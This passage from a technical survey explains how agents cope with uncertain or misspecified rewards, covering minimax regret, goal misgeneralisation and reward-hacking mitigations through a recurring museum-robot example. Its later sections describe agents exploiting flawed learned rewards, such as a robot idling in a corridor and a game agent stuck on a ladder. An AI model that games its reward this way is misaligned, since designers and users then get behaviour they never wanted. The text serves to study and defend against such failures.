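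Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, show how an agent can sometimes beat its expert. They assume that the reward weights add up to 1 and are nonnegative, meaning that every feature is desirable. The agent then maximises its smallest advantage over the expert across all such weights. This advantage can't be negative at the optimum because the agent could always copy the expert. The guarantee is relative to the expert, so the agent may still do worse than the best policy.

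For example, suppose a human worker gives 5 tours and cleans 5 floors. Policy C does one more of each, so it beats the worker by 1 for every w. But if w = 0.9, C still has a regret of 3, because the worker's behaviour didn't show that tours mattered so much more than floors.

### When the reward arrives after exploration

In the opposite case, an agent can explore now but will learn its reward later. The robot might spend a week finding its way around the museum before the owner decides what it should do. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) shows how to collect enough data to plan for any reward within a fixed bound.

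For each state, the agent finds policies that visit it often by treating reaching that state as the only goal. It then runs these policies at random, tries different actions and records where each one leads. It can neglect states that no policy reaches often, because they contribute little to the value of any policy. Once the agent receives the reward, it plans as if the recorded frequencies were the true transition probabilities. With high probability, its regret is at most ε for every bounded reward, including one chosen after seeing the data.

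With S states, A actions and tasks of fixed length, this takes on the order of S²A/ε² attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method can avoid the factor S². An agent that knows its reward in advance needs only about SA/ε². With 100 states, not knowing the reward can require about 100 times as much exploration, ignoring constants. An agent that knows its reward can work out how good each next state is, so it has to estimate only one average for each action, whereas for an arbitrary reward it has to estimate the probability of every next state.

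This is a strong guarantee for an agent that will eventually learn its reward, but it does not help one that must act without knowing the reward. Even with perfect knowledge of the museum, the robot still has a minimax regret of 18/7.

### Low regret on one menu may not carry over to another

In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, the questions that led to a provably optimal policy left most of the reward unknown. This saves effort if the agent will only face that one problem. But suppose the robot can at first choose only between C and a slower policy that gives 5 tours and cleans 5 floors. C is better for every w, so its regret is 0 and the robot has nothing to ask. If a software update then makes A and B available, C's largest regret rises to 3.

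Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, point out that a regret bound for one set of options does not generally transfer to another. The feasible policies for allocating donor hearts change with the patients, the supply of organs and clinical practice. They therefore try to learn the weights themselves. Let ŵ be the estimated weights, x the outcome of the best policy under ŵ, and y the outcome of the best policy under the true weights w. Since ŵ·y is at most ŵ·x,

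regret = w·(y − x) ≤ (w − ŵ)·(y − x) ≤ |w − ŵ| × |y − x|.

This holds for any menu of policies. Minimising regret can also lead to accurate weights if the menu is rich enough. Suppose the menu contains every vector of nonnegative outcomes with length 1, and that the weight vector also has length 1. The largest regret then equals half the square of the largest possible error in the weights, so reducing the largest regret to 0.00125 guarantees an error of at most 0.05.

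In their study, 26 people from academic communities repeatedly chose between two hypothetical results of a national allocation policy. Each result listed six outcomes, such as life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the distance hearts travel. Participants answered between 17 and 74 questions each, with an average of about 40. Life years received the highest average weight, 0.37, followed by survival on the waiting list at 0.28. Distance received the lowest, 0.04.

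The method guarantees an error of at most 0.05 for someone whose answers always fit a weighted sum. Real answers fitted less well, and the fitted weights predicted an average of 75.8% of a participant's answers to ten further random questions, or 80% without the questions that participants had found too close to call. Language models that read participants' written explanations did no better than the fitted weights.

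Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy to maximise the average of the participants' utilities. In a simulation based on US records from April to December 2019, it achieved 95% of what was possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years achieved 92%, so most of the improvement did not require precise weights. These scores were calculated with the same average weights used to train the policy, so they are evidence that the optimisation worked, but not that the weights represent what patients or the public want.

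### A known goal in a changing environment

Researchers have also considered minimax regret as a defence against goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent behaves competently in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is almost always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to that corner instead of to the cheese.

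Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the training mazes, and the reward is at most 1 per maze. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so a training method that only gets within 0.01 of the best average reward may produce this mouse. If the cheese is usually outside the corner after training, the mouse does badly. The paper's first theorem generalises the example to any pair of goals that seldom conflict in training.

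The paper's second theorem concerns policies trained to minimise the largest regret over all mazes. If a policy comes within ε of the minimum, its regret is at most ε for any mixture of mazes after training. Because the agent can see the maze, a single policy can act optimally in each one and have zero regret everywhere. The minimum is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has regret of at most ε in every maze.

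The museum robot knows the building but is unsure of its reward, unlike the mouse, whose designers know the true goal and vary the maze. The robot can't see w, so no policy has zero regret for every value of w. Abdel Sadek and colleagues modify the bound for agents that can't fully observe their environment by adding the regret that no policy can avoid. For the robot, that regret is 18/7, and better training can't reduce it.

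The experiments compared ordinary training on random mazes with methods that search for mazes where the agent has high regret. In two of three environments, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes separated the two goals. The most advanced regret-based method succeeded even when only one maze in 100,000 separated them, but it needed the exact best possible score for each maze. When it had to estimate that score from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex environment.

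Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward signal is reliable in the rare mazes that matter, but acknowledge that in practice it may not be. If the designers' reward mistakenly favours the corner in those mazes, a search for high regret will find the mazes, and the agent will learn from them to favour the corner too.

### When a relevant feature is missing

All the guarantees for an unknown reward require the true reward to be in the set that the agent considers. Suppose policy C also breaks 5 exhibits because the robot hurries between jobs. Each broken exhibit has a true reward of −1, so C is worth 1 instead of 6. The robot's features include only tours and floors, so it still calculates that C has a regret of at most 3, but C's true regret is 8 if w = 0.9.

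Asking more questions about w doesn't help. If the owner reveals that w is exactly 0.5, the robot chooses C and calculates a regret of zero, although A and B are each worth 5 and the true regret is 4. Likewise, comparing six outcomes that omit patients' quality of life after a heart transplant can't show how much people care about it.

The guarantees for learning from an expert fail in the same way. Suppose the human worker who gives 5 tours and cleans 5 floors breaks nothing. Syed and Schapire's method would choose C and calculate that it beats the worker by at least 1, but C is actually worse by 4. An agent that matches the worker's totals may or may not be safe. It can reach 5 tours and 5 floors by tossing a coin between A and B, which breaks nothing, or by following a slightly less productive version of C, and the known features don't distinguish these options.

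A worker who does 5 of each job when 6 of each is possible is either working inefficiently or avoiding something that the features leave out. So when a plan's calculated reward is much higher than that of a competent expert's behaviour, there is good reason to ask the expert about the difference before acting on the plan.

A small omission does limited harm. Suppose some reward in the set differs from the true one by at most η for every state and action. The discounted visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the value of any policy changes by at most η/(1 − γ). By the same argument as for small errors in a loss function, the regret can exceed the guaranteed amount by at most 2η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and η = 0.01, this bound is 0.4. The bound is of little use for a large omitted consequence, even one that is rare under the agent's current policy, because a different policy may cause it often.

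Reward-free exploration is less vulnerable to this problem. The owner can add a penalty for broken exhibits after the robot has explored, and the robot can plan with the data it already has. But this works only if the robot recorded what happened to the exhibits. If its description of the state covers only rooms and visitors, the robot can't calculate how many exhibits each policy would break, and the owner has to send it out again.

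## When a learned reward is only approximately right

A designer who cannot write down a reward can fit one to ratings or choices. The fitted reward may be accurate on average over the situations in the data, but an agent that plans with it can end up in situations the data hardly cover.

### Average error and the states an agent seeks out

Suppose the museum robot starts in the lobby, and at each step it can stay where it is or move between the lobby and a storeroom. A step in the lobby is worth 1, because the robot helps visitors there, and a step in the storeroom is worth 0. The data come from an earlier robot that spent 99% of its time in the lobby. The fitted reward is right for the lobby but gives the storeroom 2, so its average error over the data is only 0.02.

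With a discount factor of 0.95, staying in the lobby is worth 20. A robot that plans with the fitted reward moves to the storeroom at once. This plan is worth 39 under the fitted reward but 1 under the true reward, so the robot's regret is 19.

If the earlier robot had spent only 0.1% of its time in the storeroom, the average error would have been 0.002, and the regret would still be 19. So no average error is small enough to guarantee low regret for every data set, though a small enough error does guarantee it for a given data set. The robot prefers the storeroom only if the errors for the two rooms add up to at least 1. When 1% of the data comes from the storeroom, this requires an average error of at least 0.01, so a lower average error keeps the robot from preferring the storeroom.

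Planning also tends to pick the options whose rewards are most overestimated. Suppose there are 100 worthless storerooms, and their fitted rewards have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The fitted reward of a randomly chosen storeroom is right on average, but the highest of the 100 is about 2.5, so the robot leaves the lobby for that room and earns nothing.

A uniform error bound avoids this problem. As with a small omission from the reward, if the error is at most ε for every state and action, the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.8 when ε is 0.02. This bound is nearly tight. If the true rewards are 1 and 0.96 and both fitted rewards are 0.98, the robot may choose the storeroom and have a regret of 0.76. In the original example ε is 2, so the bound is 80, which is useless.

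Data alone cannot establish a uniform bound, because they contain no information about the rewards of states they leave out. The designer needs another reason to trust the fitted reward in those states, such as knowing that similar states have similar rewards.

### How coverage limits regret

If the data cover the states that a policy will visit, average error is enough. Suppose no state and action makes up more than C times as large a share of the policy's discounted visits as of the data. The policy's average error is then at most C times the average error over the data. Adding the possible errors for the chosen policy and the best one gives

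regret ≤ (C for the chosen policy + C for the best policy) × average error / (1 − γ).

The robot that moves to the storeroom makes 95% of its discounted visits there, compared with 1% in the data, so its C is 95. C is about 1 for the policy of staying in the lobby. The bound is 38, twice the actual regret. If half the data had come from each room, the bound would have been 1.6 for the same average error of 0.02.

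Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove a similar bound for squared error in one-step problems, where the agent sees a case, takes one action and receives one reward. Adding the same number to the fitted rewards of all actions does not change the choice, so they first shift the errors in each case to average zero over the recorded actions. Suppose the records contain some action with probability p. If the error for that action is Δ, the errors for the other actions must balance it, so the mean squared error is at least pΔ²/(1 − p). Rearranging gives

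|Δ| ≤ √(1/p − 1) × root-mean-square error.

If an agent takes the action with the highest fitted reward, its regret is at most the error in the fitted reward for that action plus the error for the best action. Suppose doctors at a clinic gave treatment A to 96% of patients of every kind and treatment B to 4%, and the fitted reward has a root-mean-square error of 0.05. The agent's regret is then at most 0.49.

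A cautious agent can do better by subtracting the largest possible overestimate from each policy's estimated value. Here it subtracts 0.24 for always giving B and 0.01 for always giving A. The bound on its regret then depends only on how well the records cover the best policy. If A is best for every patient, the regret is at most 0.02, but if B is best, the bound is still 0.49.

Before treating anyone new, the clinic can count how often each treatment appears in its records and so check the coverage of any policy it is considering. Unless every treatment is common, however, it must know which policy is best to check that policy's coverage. The cautious agent also needs a bound on its error in advance, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a useful bound may be hard to obtain when no reward in the agent's class is exactly right.

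### A limit for every learner

Lee and colleagues also prove that no learner can avoid some dependence on coverage and misspecification. Write κ for the smallest average squared error of any reward in the learner's class. The class contains 2ᵈ rewards, all between 0 and R, and the learner has N ratings. Every action has a probability of at least 1/C in the data. The theorem requires C ≥ 2, κ ≤ R²/(32C) and N ≥ Cd. There are then problems in which, for every learner, some possible true reward leads to an expected regret of at least

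[√(Cκ) + R√(Cd/N)] / 48.

The second term shrinks as ratings accumulate, but the first does not. The learner may use any method and may know everything about the problem except the true reward.

The first term comes from cases in which every reward in the class gives two actions the same value. Their true values differ by √(2Cκ), and the rarer action is better in some cases and worse in others, with no pattern for the learner to find. The average squared error stays small because the data contain the rarer action only one time in C. There are also so many different cases that the learner gets little information about any one of them from the ratings and can hardly do better than guess. With R = 1, C = 25 and κ = 0.001, the true values differ by 0.22. Guessing has an expected regret of 0.056, and the proof shows that no learner can guarantee less than 0.028.

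The number of cases in the construction grows with N. In a single problem with a fixed number of cases, enough ratings would eventually reveal the better action in each. The theorem also concerns average error. The uniform error in these problems is 0.22, and a designer who knew that would not have expected low regret. One-step problems are a special case of sequential ones, so the limit also applies to any guarantee that covers all sequential problems.

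Misspecification can also mislead a learner whose data cover every action well. Another construction by Lee and colleagues can be read as a museum comparing guided tours with audio guides. Visitors rate tours 0.125 higher than audio guides on any given day, and rate both 0.75 higher on holidays. Half the ratings come from holidays. The museum gives tours to a quarter of visitors on holidays and three quarters on ordinary days, so the average rating is 0.31 for tours and 0.56 for audio guides.

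Suppose the designer compares two candidate rewards, neither of which depends on the day. The first assigns 0.125 to tours and 0 to audio guides, which is the correct difference. The second uses the two average ratings. The second has the lower average squared error, 0.11 against 0.28, and more ratings make the designer more confident in it. But it wrongly ranks audio guides first, which leads to a regret of 0.125.

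Fitting the differences between ratings from the same day removes the holiday effect and selects the right reward. In a test on language model responses, with 512 scored responses per training prompt, Lee and colleagues found that fitting the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt lowered regret by 10% to 24% compared with fitting the scores themselves. But fitting the scores worked better in simulations where the class contained the true reward and the data rarely compared the actions that mattered. Taking differences cancels only errors that are the same for every action, and Lee and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether real errors have this form.

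### Treating a means as an end

A reward learned from human choices can be badly wrong even if it predicts those choices perfectly. People often choose something because of what it leads to, and a learner may infer that they want it for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a slight confusion of this kind can produce the worst possible policy.

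They define the value of a state as the total reward that an optimal policy would collect from there on, measured relative to its long-run average. A fitted reward confuses reward with value to degree β if, apart from scale and an added constant, it equals

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value.

The example has three states, which we can read as parts of the robot's job. In the lobby, the robot has a 1% chance at each step of finding a group of visitors. It leads the group down a corridor for a reward of −1, then gives a tour for a reward of 100 and returns to the lobby. It can also stay in the lobby or the corridor indefinitely. The best policy always moves on and earns an average reward of 0.97 per step.

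| | Lobby | Corridor | Tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Value relative to the lobby | 0 | 97.1 | 99.0 |
| Fitted reward if β = 5% | 0 | 3.9 | 99.95 |

Under the fitted reward, staying in the corridor earns 3.9 per step, while giving tours earns only 1.02 because groups are rare. The robot therefore keeps its first group in the corridor forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can have. It behaves this way for any β above about 2%. The error of 4.9 for the corridor is small compared with the reward for a tour, but five times what the best policy earns per step.

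By the theorem, however small the minimum β is, the fitted reward leads to −1 if the tour is valuable enough and groups are rare enough. But in any given museum, a small enough β is harmless. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever high rewards are hard to repeat and some step towards them is easy to repeat but earns little reward itself. They have proved the theorem only for the three-state example.

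They also show how the confusion can arise. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour and are assumed to favour the clip with more reward in it. Suppose they also count the reward they expect after the clip ends. If the clips show single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the fitted reward equals the value plus a constant, which is complete confusion (β = 1). The robot then stays in the corridor even if a tour is worth only slightly more than 1.01.

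Similarly, an agent trained with a learned reward to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge stayed at the top of a ladder that it had to climb to reach a key. Rewarding progress need not cause this. If the robot's bonus at each step is the change in value, it earns no bonus for staying in the corridor.

A designer cannot calculate β without knowing the true reward. But with a model of the environment, the designer can calculate how much time the robot would spend in each state before running the planned policy. If the robot would never leave the corridor, the designer can easily ask the owner whether they want that.

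### The worst reward with a given correlation

An agent can also plan for the worst reward that still resembles the one it has. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start from an approximate reward, the proxy, and a reference policy, such as an existing controller. They consider the class of all rewards that have a given correlation ρ with the proxy over the reference policy's discounted visits. They scale the proxy and these rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the same visits, which does not change the best policy for any of them. The reference policy's average reward is therefore 0 under every reward in the class.

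Each reward in the class equals

ρ × proxy + √(1 − ρ²) × e,

where e has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. For a new policy, let L be the ratio of its visits to the reference policy's visits in each state and action, let p be its average proxy reward, and let χ² be the variance of L. We can split L − 1 into p × proxy and a remainder with variance χ² − p². The most harmful e is the one that points exactly against this remainder, so the lowest average reward is

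ρp − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − p²).

Liu and colleagues derive this with Lagrange multipliers and train the agent to maximise it. Suppose the reference robot spends equal time in rooms A, B and C, which have proxy rewards of 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

| Policy | Worst case if ρ = 0.4 | Worst case if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 |
| Always in A | −0.16 | 0.79 |
| Two thirds in A, one third in B | 0.33 | 0.73 |

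If ρ is 0.4, the worst-case reward function for a robot that stays in A assigns −0.16 to A and 1.30 to B, so spending some time in B is a useful hedge. Overestimating the correlation is more serious here than underestimating it. A designer who assumes 0.9 keeps the robot in A, where it may do worse than the reference policy if the true correlation is 0.4. Assuming 0.4 when the true correlation is 0.9 gives up only 0.06 of the guarantee. The worst case improves with ρ whenever p is positive, so the designer needs only a lower bound on the correlation.

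The formula gives no guarantee for a policy that visits states the reference policy never visits, because the rewards there could be anything.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. They compared it with ORPO, an earlier method that optimises the proxy directly but penalises departures from the reference policy. The table gives average rewards in standard deviations above the reference policy's average.

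| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, new method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Blood glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model training | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The new method had a better worst case in every task but a lower true reward in three of the five. Its guarantees were also weaker than they should have been, evidently because training stopped well short of the optimum. The reference policy has a worst case of exactly 0, so a policy that maximised the formula could not fall below 0, yet all five trained policies did. The worst-case figures also leave out visits to states that the reference policy never reaches.

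Restricting the class of rewards to weighted sums of known features produced positive guarantees of 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task. But the traffic proxy used speed instead of commuting time, and the pandemic proxy left out political costs. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the worst cases with the true reward's features, the guarantees fell to −0.12 for traffic and −0.17 for the pandemic.

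The assumed correlation made a large difference. In the tomato task, the reference policy had a true reward of 6.0 in the original units. Training with a correlation of 0.4 raised this to 8.2, while training with 0.1 or 0.9 lowered it to below 0.5. Imperfect training may explain part of this. In the traffic task, a policy trained for a correlation of 0.9 had a worst case of −9,330 at that correlation, compared with −22 for the policy trained for 0.3.

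A designer can estimate the correlation before the new policy runs by labeling a sample of the reference policy's visits with their true rewards. With 100 independent labels and a sample correlation of 0.4, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.55, so a careful designer would plan with 0.22. Such a sample can still miss a rare disaster. Suppose one visit in 10,000 leads to a loss of 500 standard deviations that the proxy does not reflect. Such visits lower a correlation of 0.4 to 0.08, but a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of containing none.

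### Repairing a reward after the agent exploits it

A designer who can afford some bad behaviour can let the agent exploit the reward and then correct it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, repeat three steps:

1. Find the best policy for the current reward.
2. Ask a person to compare runs of this policy with runs of a reference policy.
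3. Use all the comparisons so far to learn a correction, and add it to the original reward.

In the storeroom example, the person first compares a robot that sits in the storeroom with one that stays in the lobby, and prefers the one in the lobby. Either raising the lobby's reward or lowering the storeroom's would fit this answer. The method penalises corrections to the preferred run, so it lowers the storeroom's reward. It also penalises corrections to any pair of runs that the original reward already ranked correctly.

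Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think reward hacking usually happens because the learned reward is too high in a few places, and both penalties are suited to that error. They weaken the penalties over time so that the comparisons can also correct other kinds of error.

This approach collects data where planning leads the agent, so the original data do not have to cover those places. It may still take many rounds. In the example with 100 storerooms, about 16 have a fitted reward above the lobby's, and the robot may have to try each of them unless a correction for one room carries over to similar ones. People also compare whole runs instead of short clips. This reduces the risk of treating a means as an end, because a person can see that a run that stays in the corridor contains no tour.

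On benchmarks for reward hacking, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, for a variant that explores deliberately, total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, at the same rate as for earlier methods apart from constants. This result holds when there are finitely many states and actions and a run's total reward is a weighted sum of known features.

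Even when total regret grows slowly, the first mistake can do a lot of harm. The designer cannot check in advance how many repairs the reward will need, because each fault appears only after the agent has exploited it. If the comparisons use simulated runs, these mistakes do little harm, but the simulator has to include whatever the reward left out, such as the exhibits that the robot breaks.
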